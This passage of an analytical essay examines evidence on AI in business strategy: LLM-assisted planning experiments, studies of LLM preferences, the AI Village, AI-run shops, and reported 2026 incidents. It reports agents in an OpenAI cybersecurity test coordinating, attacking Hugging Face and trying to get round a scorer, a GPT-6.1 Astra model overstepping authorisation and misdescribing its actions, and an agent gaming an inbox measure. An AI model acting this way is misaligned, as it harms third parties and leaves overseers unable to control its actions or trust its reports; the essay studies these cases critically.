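The evidence about people's own thinking is firmer. Whether or not they had a time limit, people with the LLM felt less ownership of their lists, felt more overloaded, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. They even felt more time pressure when they had unlimited time. These effects could matter in a firm, because an owner who can't remember why she chose supermarkets will find it harder to notice when the reasons no longer hold, or to explain the choice to her roasters. But the participants were judging strangers' products for a small fee, and people may feel differently about their own business.

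### More confidence than quality

A tool built for strategy might support people's reasoning better than a general chatbot. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) designed one called Aristotle, which guides managers through the theory-based approach that Felin and Zenger helped develop. The manager states a theory of why a strategy would create value, then tests and revises it. Their experiment used three of the full tool's ten AI assistants. One proposed theories, another explained and coached, and the third sent each request to one of those two.

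In December 2024, 976 managers with an average of four years of managerial experience had to plan a profitable technology start-up that would cut restaurant food waste by half within five years. Each wrote a plan alone and estimated its chance of success. They then revised the plan alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated both versions from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI.

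Compared with revising alone, revising with GPT-4o improved the experts' rating of the plan by 0.26 points and raised their estimate of its chance of success by 6 percentage points. Revising with Aristotle improved neither, but managers who used it raised their own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points more than those who worked alone, about twice the increase with GPT-4o. Managers were already optimistic about their first drafts, giving them a 63 per cent chance of success on average.

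The special-purpose tool therefore improved people's plans less than an ordinary chatbot did, but raised their optimism more. Camuffo and colleagues say they deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a reduced version of the tool and a fairly simple problem. The reduced version left out the assistants that test a theory, and those assistants might have tempered people's confidence.

Aristotle's effects differed between groups of users. Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of experience in management, it improved the experts' rating by 0.42 points. Among the 113 participants with PhDs, it raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 points with no clear improvement in quality. Camuffo and colleagues conclude that a tool's design has to fit its users. They also write that the experienced managers improved without inflated confidence, but those managers' confidence rose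 by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 for Aristotle's users as a whole. Their better plans may have justified the increase.

These subgroup results need to be replicated before anyone designs a tool around them. The analysis of the two subgroups estimates 32 effects, so one or two would look significant by chance even if AI had made no difference. The improvement among experienced managers only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046).

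The chat records also make it hard to tell whether the experts were rating the participants' work or the chatbot's. Of the 603 people whose messages the researchers analysed, 39 per cent asked only one question, often a request to do the whole task. Among PhD holders, 64 per cent of those with Aristotle stopped after one question, compared with 34 per cent of those with GPT-4o. A participant could improve a plan by pasting in the chatbot's text, and that improvement would not show better human judgement. A fourth group of plans, revised by GPT-4o alone, would have helped to separate the chatbot's contribution from the participants'.

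### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested how an AI adviser affected real businesses. They randomly gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. According to the study's online appendix, 640 people took part and 322 of them had the AI adviser. The participants' average age was 26, and many sold food, clothes or farm produce. They reported their revenue and profit in seven surveys between May and November 2023, four of them after the adviser became available.

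On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But businesses that had started in the lower half did nearly 10 per cent worse because of it, while those in the upper half may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after a correction for testing several effects at once. A published summary of the researchers' 2026 magazine article overstates the evidence by saying without qualification that AI boosted high performers' results by 15 per cent.

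Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* explains that everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising, along with ideas that suited their own business. Weaker performers more often acted on the generic ones, which reduced their margins and raised their costs. Stronger performers chose ideas that fitted their circumstances. One cybercafé owner, for example, began renting out gaming accessories.

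Of these experiments, the Kenyan one gives the best evidence that the person matters when people and AI make decisions together. Similar advice seems to have helped one group and harmed the other, depending on how people used it. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' argument that a tool is worth more to someone who can tell which action suits the situation.

The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers randomly assigned the adviser but not the success of the business. Owners of struggling businesses may have cut prices because they couldn't afford anything more ambitious, rather than because they judged the advice badly. In their February 2024 draft, the researchers attributed the weaker group's losses to harder questions, but they dropped that explanation from the published version.

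Even if the stronger owners did choose better, that may be because they had information the adviser lacked, since it received only what they typed into WhatsApp. An AI system with access to a shop's sales records and local prices might have rejected the bad ideas itself. The researchers also measured success by revenue and profit. By that measure, an owner who used the advice to earn the same money in fewer hours gained nothing, even if she wanted free time.

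The Kenyan results are the reverse of those at Boston Consulting Group, where weaker performers gained most from AI on the tasks that suited it. This may be because the consultants could get a good grade by handing in good text from GPT-4, while the Kenyan shopkeepers had to choose among several suggestions, pay for one and carry it out. Most strategic decisions are more like the shopkeepers', since someone has to choose an option and act on it.

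### When people overrule AI

People who take advice from AI can follow bad suggestions or reject good ones. Camuffo and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015, 2018) in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make small mistakes, even when their own judgement was worse. They became much more willing to use it when they could adjust its answers slightly.

By contrast, after one session in the food-waste experiment, managers' self-reported tendency to rely on AI had risen by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale with GPT-4o and by 0.18 with Aristotle, relative to people who worked alone. But relying on AI did no obvious harm in this task. People who were more inclined to rely on it beforehand improved their plans slightly more, although that result was only marginally significant.

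Whether people should overrule an AI system depends on how good the system is as well as on how good their own judgement is. Suppose the coffee firm's owner often chooses between two options with an AI system's advice. She doubts 60 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of its right ones, and whenever she doubts one, she takes the other option. If the system is right 70 times in 100, she corrects 18 mistakes and introduces 14, so she is right 74 times. If a new version is right 90 times in 100, she corrects 6 mistakes and introduces 18, so she is right 78 times. Her judgement is no worse than before, but she would now do better to accept every recommendation. To improve on the new version while still doubting 60 per cent of its wrong recommendations, she would have to doubt fewer than one in fifteen of its right ones.

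Experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o are a poor guide to the value of human review today, because those models may have given bad advice more often than current ones do, leaving people more mistakes to catch. If newer models make fewer mistakes, people who review their advice as before could do more harm than good. This matters for the economic claim but not for the authority claim.

A firm could measure the value of overriding its AI system by having managers record their own choices before they see the system's recommendations, then comparing both with the results. It would soon have enough cases to judge overrides of daily prices, but it would have few cases involving strategy.

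### Effects that take longer than an experiment

Experienced managers seemed to benefit most from Aristotle, and in Kenya it was owners whose businesses were already doing well. Most of them probably developed their judgement without an LLM. We can't learn from a one-session experiment whether the next generation will develop the same judgement if AI does the work that used to train them. Research on chess gives some reason for hope, since Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), whose work Camuffo and colleagues discuss, found that chess computers helped players who lacked human training partners. But people who train against a computer may see fewer of the peculiar mistakes that human opponents make, and so have less chance to learn how to exploit them.

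Even the Kenyan experiment covered only about two and a half months of results, according to Columbia Business School. A shop that advertises or cuts its prices to build a base of regular customers can report lower profits for that long before the strategy works. Some of the reported losses may therefore reflect investments that later succeeded, although the researchers' account of shrinking margins makes this unlikely to explain all of them.

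Goals can also change over time. In the Kickstarter and food-waste experiments, the researchers told participants what to aim for, and the work ended when they submitted an answer. Participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their strategy or persuade colleagues to follow it, and they had no chance to discover a year later that they wanted something else. Like most tests of AI alone, these experiments therefore provide little evidence about choosing a goal.

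### Whether firms' strategies become more alike

If many firms consult the same few LLMs, they may end up with similar strategies. Research on writing supports this concern. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that stories people wrote with AI were more creative and enjoyable, but also more alike. Boussioux and colleagues, who studied business ideas, argue that users can reduce this similarity by prompting for variety.

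In the start-up experiment, Kanis and colleagues found that the lists of people with the LLM were further from the average list. This does not show that the LLM made people's lists less alike, because lists can be far from the average and close to one another. Suppose twelve people without AI mention only price and design, while eight people with AI all mention the same ten topics. The eight lists are identical, but they are further from the overall average than the other twelve. In the experiment, people who covered more categories also tended to be much further from the average (a correlation of 0.80), so the result may mostly reflect longer lists. To test for convergence, the researchers would need to compare the LLM users' lists with one another.

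Bonelli's study of venture capitalists, which Felin cited against AI strategy, looked at real investments. Firms that adopted data tools moved towards start-ups that resembled past ones. They also became better at avoiding failures but less likely to back the rare start-up that becomes a huge success. The study was observational, so some firms may have adopted the tools because they already planned to invest more cautiously.

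The tools in Bonelli's study were mainly databases and predictive models for screening start-ups, from before LLMs were in wide use. The finding would probably also apply to an investor who has an LLM score new companies by their resemblance to past successes. It is less likely to apply to one who asks an LLM for the best argument for a company that the usual models reject. Unlike a predictive model, an LLM can argue for or against a company, so its effect depends more on what the investor asks it to do.

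Firms can also harm one another by taking the same advice. In the model by Neshenko and Ryall, AI agents settled on strategies that kept prices high, but generic advice could just as easily push prices down. A café that cuts its prices by 10 per cent may win customers from the café next door. If both cafés cut their prices on the advice of the same LLM, neither gains an advantage and each earns less per cup. The Kenyan experiment would have missed most of this effect, because its 640 entrepreneurs worked in many trades and were spread across the country.

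## Whether AI systems form goals of their own

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the goal and the person or AI system worked towards it. Some AI systems may also have goals that nobody assigned. An AI system has such a goal if its choices tend towards the same result in different situations without an instruction to pursue it. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Researchers have looked for such goals in LLMs' choices between imaginary outcomes, in the projects agents take up when free to choose, and in what agents do when an assigned task goes wrong.

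### Fitting a utility function to an LLM's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 LLMs on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked it to answer only "A" or "B" to say which state of the world it would prefer. They asked about each pair several times in both orders.

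They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks all the outcomes and predicts the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose one outcome has an average utility of 1.2 and another 0.6, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose the first about 73 per cent of the time.

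Larger models' choices fitted such a function better. The largest models' choices formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested, whereas coin tosses would produce one a quarter of the time. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

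Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose these values. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that they come from training data, because large models from different companies have similar rankings.

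The ten-to-one figure is less reliable than the ranking behind it. The researchers got it by fitting the utility of N lives to the curve a ln N + b, with a separate a and b for each country. If b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States, and a is 0.5 for the United States, one Japanese life is worth e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, American lives. If a is 1, it is worth only about three. A small change in a, which sets how steeply utility rises with the number of lives, can therefore change the exchange rate a great deal.

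### Whether the preferences are stable

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, covering religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 89 per cent for every model and subject. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues reported is therefore probably real, at least for this kind of question.

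But the paper also reports that the outcomes the models preferred, according to their fitted utilities, did not work as incentives. A person who cares about an animal charity might work harder if doing well earned the charity a donation. If an LLM always ranks the charity first but works no harder for it, the ranking describes how the LLM answers questions and gives little reason to call the charity's success one of the LLM's goals.

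Other critics doubt that a model has a single ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which a company deploys it. It cites earlier questionnaire studies in which answers shifted with prompt language, question order and answer format. It also notes that Mazeika and colleagues treated leftover inconsistencies as random variation. Their method averages over the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" would count as indifferent between the two outcomes. Averaging is sensible for estimating a preference, but it hides how easily the layout of a question can change the answer.

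The wording of a question also affects the preferences a model expresses. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu and colleagues compared the preferences that models state with those they reveal in more specific situations. For example, they asked in several wordings whether pay should depend on the value a worker adds. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that they found the stated and revealed preferences diverged substantially. It also cites research by Rozen and colleagues showing that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

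*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model may switch between several rankings, which would fit both the consistency and the shifting answers. Suppose an LLM that advises the coffee firm ranks profit above jobs and jobs above the environment in 60 per cent of conversations, and reverses the order in the other 40 per cent. Its majority answer for every pair would match the first ranking, so that ranking alone would get a perfect score on the accuracy test that Mazeika and colleagues used, which counts only majority answers. But the owner would still get advice based on the opposite priorities in four conversations out of ten.

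One ranking can't reproduce the percentages, though. If all three utilities vary equally, two steps of 60 per cent imply that the model would prefer profit to the environment about 69 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore detect a mixture by checking how often a model makes each choice, not only which choice it makes most often.

### Systems that invent their own tasks

Preferences between given outcomes don't show that a system can come up with a goal. Researchers in open-ended learning have built systems that come up with goals in the limited sense of generating their own tasks. Voyager, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, played the video game Minecraft. A program gave GPT-4 a description of what the player was carrying, what was nearby and which tasks had succeeded or failed, and GPT-4 proposed the next task. For a player who started in a desert, it might propose collecting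 sand and cactus before looking for iron. Voyager then wrote code to carry out the task, checked the result and stored working code for later use.

Voyager chose its own tasks, but each was a subgoal of an aim its designers had written into the prompt. That aim was to discover as many diverse things as possible.

A system that looks only for tasks it can learn may spend its time on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. To avoid this, OMNI, by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune (2023), first picked out tasks on which the learner was making progress, then asked an LLM which of them were interesting, given what the learner could already do. The LLM's judgments came from text in which people had written about what interested or bored them, and from the researchers' prompt.

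The philosopher Frank Martela argues that Voyager has free will in a functional sense, according to Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will*. His test is whether a system acts towards goals, chooses between options and controls its behaviour. Voyager may well pass, but the test doesn't require a system to choose its final goal, so an employee who only follows someone else's strategy might pass too. Voyager had no chance to reject its final goal of discovering diverse things.

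### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village comes closer to offering that chance. AI Digest, a research group that tracks what AI systems can do, runs this public experiment with agents from several companies. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organisers usually assign a goal, but in some weeks they let the agents choose.

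In the first of these weeks, in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished an eight-article newsletter about AI. Claude Opus 4 took up 2048, a puzzle in which players merge numbered tiles. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* says it mastered the game by making its first 128 tile, but reaching 2048 takes four more doublings. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed that the agents record faults in the Village's computers, and they spent most of the week doing so. The faults were probably the agents' own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's accounts of this week and the others, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies.

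When the agents next had a free week, in October, an organiser told them that the supposed bugs weren't real and asked them not to work on bugs or spreadsheets (AI Digest). In December the agents chose more varied projects, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a page showing the Village's activity live (AI Digest, 2025). In another free week, in February 2026, some agents believed they had published work online, but the uploads had failed without warning (AI Digest, 2026).

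The agents also once elected a leader to choose the goal for everyone. DeepSeek-V3.2 won in a runoff after a three-way tie. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, the agents then spent three days repairing a text-based game, and each of their four emergency fixes introduced new faults. They eventually released the game.

These agents could pick a project without help, and many persisted with it, but they were much worse at noticing when a project had stopped being worthwhile. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks, according to the organisers' review of 2025 on the AI Village blog. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for two weeks as if it was trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong place. The organisers asked Gemini 3 Pro to empty its inbox, and it archived every email at once. This met the measure but left anyone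 who had written to it without a reply, a small example of Goodhart's law.

No score can show that a newsletter is a better use of a free week than a puzzle. The bug reports are easier to judge, because an agent that aims to document real faults fails at its own goal if the faults don't exist. But poor computer skills caused some of these failures, so they may reveal little about the agents' priorities. Newer models that make fewer mistakes might choose better goals, or they might only complete more of the same kinds of work, such as spreadsheets.

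The free weeks are also weak evidence that the agents had goals beforehand. Telling an LLM to choose a goal is an assignment, and it will respond as it would to any other request. To test for a lasting goal, AI Digest could give twenty copies of one model the same free week, each working separately. If most of them chose the same kind of project, and returned to it when given other work, the choice would look less like an arbitrary answer to a prompt. The weeks that GPT-5 and o3 spent on spreadsheets come closer to this test than the free weeks, because the organisers had asked for something else.

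### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not asked them to communicate or to attack the company. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

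METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Because of a flaw in the test, many had received impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They could already produce correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had reached them, and they spent days trying to get round that check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put it in place.

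Most of this fits an ordinary chain of subgoals. The agents had to solve a task, a passing score indicated that they had solved it, and understanding the scorer was a step towards that score. When the task was impossible, the agents could not pass by solving it, but they still pursued the score. A reader of the investigator Ajeya Cotra's account commented that talk of rogue agents may be unnecessary, since the system might simply be trying very hard to complete its task.

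That explanation works less well for how the agents treated one another. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and others pressed them to do so. Many helped their peers when it brought no particular benefit to their own task. Nobody had assigned the group's success as a goal, and an agent that gave up its own chance of passing can't have been helping the group in order to pass. The agents may have wanted the group to succeed for its own sake, or they may have been reproducing the teamwork common in the text they learnt from.

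METR's evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that shaped their actions. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of its analysis of about 1,300 very long records. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, although the others may never have found the shared messages. The finding is therefore good evidence that aims nobody assigned can arise and spread among agents, but poor evidence of how often a typical agent forms one.

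A subgoal could also become a final goal if a system came to value it even after it had stopped being useful. AI 2027, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, describes AI systems that come to value resources, and other things that help with almost any goal, for their own sake. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group gave this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and said that an AI system's exact goals are very hard to predict. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) set out a range of possibilities for the project before the group settled on one. Investigators could check whether a subgoal had become a final goal by removing the original task and seeing whether the agents still pursued the subgoal. The Hugging Face agents were not tested this way, because they were still pursuing a passing score.

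### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 100, a model that overstepped 3 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of not overstepping in any of them.

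The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in this respect, and in late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026) also reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests described its actions inaccurately.

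According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Suppose the coffee firm's owner asks an agent to book a canning plant for March, but every plant is full. An agent that gives up at once is little use to her, but one that gets into a plant's booking system and cancels another customer's order has served her goal by means she never authorised and wouldn't accept.

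These reports don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a final goal of its own. They describe a model that pursued users' goals too far and then misreported what it had done. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to delegate work but keep control of strategy, because the means a model chooses can commit a firm as much as the choice of goal does. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said that its documents and spreadsheets followed users' directions more closely. Following directions about a spreadsheet is a much easier test than stopping when a task can't be done with permission.

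### Having a goal and choosing a good one

LLMs have fairly consistent preferences that their developers probably never chose, and agents sometimes pursue aims that conflict with their instructions. This evidence weakens one argument for keeping people in charge of strategy, which is that AI has no goals, so somebody has to supply them. But a system can acquire a goal without being good at choosing one. GPT-4o picked up its way of valuing human lives as a pattern in training, rather than by comparing several ways and choosing the best.

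People also pick up many of their values without choosing them, so a goal isn't worthless just because it came from training. But people can question a goal and give it up, as the coffee firm's owner did when she realised what a failed launch would mean for her roasters. The AI Village agents kept recording false bugs until an organiser asked them to stop, and the Hugging Face agents built large projects on a mistaken belief about the scorer. People persist with pointless projects too, and no one has fairly compared them with agents. Still, these cases give little reason to trust the agents' choice of goals.

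Evidence that AI systems have goals can therefore strengthen the case for human authority. An owner who learns that her manager has undisclosed interests has more reason to keep the final decision, however capable the manager is. But approving the manager's decisions one at a time may not protect her. Mazeika and colleagues had to combine a very large number of GPT-4o's choices to find how it valued different nationalities. A hospital board that approved an AI system's priorities patient by patient might never notice that nationality had affected them.

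This argument for human authority would no longer hold if developers could give a system better goals and prove that they had done so. Mazeika and colleagues made an early attempt by retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on profiles drawn from American census data. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training set. But the researchers themselves had chosen to copy an assembly's preferences, and even a perfect match would not have shown that those were the right ones to copy.

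## Businesses run by AI agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried having one AI agent set another's targets. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the two agents ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which made the Vending-Bench simulation, helped run the project, and in 2026 it put agents in charge of a shop and a café that are open to the public. These businesses have real suppliers, staff and customers, unlike the simulations.

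### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

The office shop began in 2025 as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. People chose the kind of business and the location. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop at a loss. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

Most of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with its goals. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

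Claudius also offered employees a 25 per cent discount. When one pointed out that almost every customer was an employee, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree, and expected better instructions and tools to fix many of the problems.

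### Targets from an AI chief executive

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could now browse the web, look up its customers' history and see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also gave it a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to put Claudius under more pressure to perform.

Cash could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message it congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, which was 208 per cent of the target. It gave the quarterly target as $15,000, of which the shop had earned $2,649.20, or 17.7 per cent. Cash put the remainder at $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80. It also insisted on a margin of at least 50 per cent, so an item that cost $5 had to sell for at least $10.

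These targets were subgoals, because people had already decided that the shop should make money. Anthropic doesn't explain how Cash chose the $15,000 target or say whether the shop met it. Revenue was an odd target for a shop that had been selling goods below cost, although the margin rule would have prevented such sales if Claudius had followed it.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

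Refunds can cost far more than discounts. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20 per cent discount reduces the profit from $4 to $2. If the customer gets a full refund and keeps the item, the shop loses $6, which is $10 worse than a full-price sale. The shop would have to avoid five discounts to make up for one such refund. Cash had reduced the kind of generosity that worried Anthropic, but much of it may have continued in a more expensive form. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

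Anthropic thought that procedures had helped more. Whenever a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before replying. A target of avoiding sales at a loss is little help to an agent that hasn't checked what an item costs. Claudius's prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, did well at designing and ordering custom clothing. Anthropic attributed this partly to Clothius having a clearly separate job.

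Cash was supposed to catch Claudius's mistakes, but both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. When an engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, both agents liked the idea, and Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A panel made up of copies of one LLM can fail in the same way. On some nights, Cash and Claudius also sent each other messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

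Anthropic can't say how much Cash, the AI chief executive, helped or harmed the business, because too much else changed. The agents got better models, instructions and tools, the shop opened branches in New York and London, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic could have learned more by running one branch with a chief executive and another without one. It also corrected some of Cash's behaviour with firmer instructions, so the trial is poor evidence about what a better-designed AI manager could do.

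People kept control of several important decisions. Claudius had to check with a person before buying stock, and employees' demand led Anthropic to expand to other cities. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The organisers had to take back control and give it to Cash. Claudius's mistake was letting a customer talk it into giving away authority it didn't have, rather than setting a bad target.

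### Who decides at Andon Labs

Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026 and a café in Stockholm later that month. An agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, manages the shop, and another called Mona manages the café. In June, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* that the company's agents were running businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His claim is true, at most, of the everyday decisions.

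| Decision | Anthropic's office shop | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of business | People | People | People |
| Location and starting budget | People | People | People |
| Products and prices | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Choice of staff | Agent had no authority to hire | Agent | Agent |
| Paying suppliers | Agent, after checking with a person | Agent | Agent |

For the shop, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the company gave Luna a debit card and a single instruction, to turn the money into a profitable business. Luna interviewed and chose the staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm Luna can do to them.

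Accounts of what Luna decides alone conflict. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, but adds that it consults "the Board" about strategic uncertainties and other matters. Luna told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions itself and has a board of advisers at Andon Labs. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes.

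None of this is strong evidence, because an LLM can misdescribe its own work and the reporter was describing one visit. A log of every decision and who approved it would settle whether Luna refers hard strategic questions to people. If Luna does, the shop is closer to the division of labour that Csaszar and colleagues recommend than to a business without human decision-makers.

The shop's website carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but Andon Labs holds the lease and can end the experiment. The only goal Andon Labs gave Luna was to make money, but the company calls the shop a controlled experiment, not a business it expects to profit from, according to AI Directory. Andon Labs could therefore consider the shop a success if it learns how agents behave, even if the shop loses money.

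### A slow-life shop in San Francisco

Luna did choose a strategy, one that a human shopkeeper might also have chosen. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that the shop is in Cow Hollow, a district of expensive boutiques, bars and gyms, and that Luna decided to contrast with its neighbours by selling a "slow life" of board games, books and candles. The Andon Market website says the shop believes in things that take time and last a lifetime.

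The stock fits this idea only in part. Luna told Sherwood News that it also sold tungsten cubes, and an employee said many of the products came from Amazon, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. The shop's poor sales therefore can't show whether the strategy was wrong or Luna carried it out badly.

After about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left of its original $100,000. The AI had cost about $20,000. *Entrepreneur* had reported in August that Luna was "down $62,000", possibly confusing the loss with the amount left.

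The shop probably lost more than its bank balance shows. If it started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and the AI costs bring the total to $57,500, which would leave only $2,500 for stock, furniture and several people's wages. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of these costs from another account.

The rent would have been a problem for any manager. If half of the shop's revenue was left after paying for the goods, it would need sales of $15,000 a month to cover the rent alone, and it was selling about $4,000. People chose the lease, so Luna isn't responsible for the rent. But Luna's profit forecast was wrong. It predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, while the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

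Buying from the shop was also harder than it needed to be. The clerk was not allowed to sell the SFGate reporter an Olipop, a brand of soda. The reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna told him that the shop didn't sell lollipops. An owner who cared mainly about profit would have let the clerk sell the soda.

Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Staff arrived late 27 times without receiving a warning. Luna may have valued its employees' wellbeing more than sales, although its instruction mentioned only profit. If so, nobody had assigned it that priority, and researchers have found similar unassigned priorities in LLMs' answers to questions. Petersson welcomed the kindness but said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests.

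A simpler explanation for some of Luna's leniency may be that it had forgotten its own rules. Luna wrote an employee handbook in the spring, but the handbook later disappeared from its memory. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee for repeated lateness in August only after people at Andon Labs reminded it of the rules. If forgetting the rules made Luna lenient, its tolerance of lateness reveals little about what it valued. But the reminder may also have hinted at what Andon Labs expected. Andon Labs could have tested whether the rules alone would change Luna's behavior by restoring the handbook without comment and waiting for the next late arrival.

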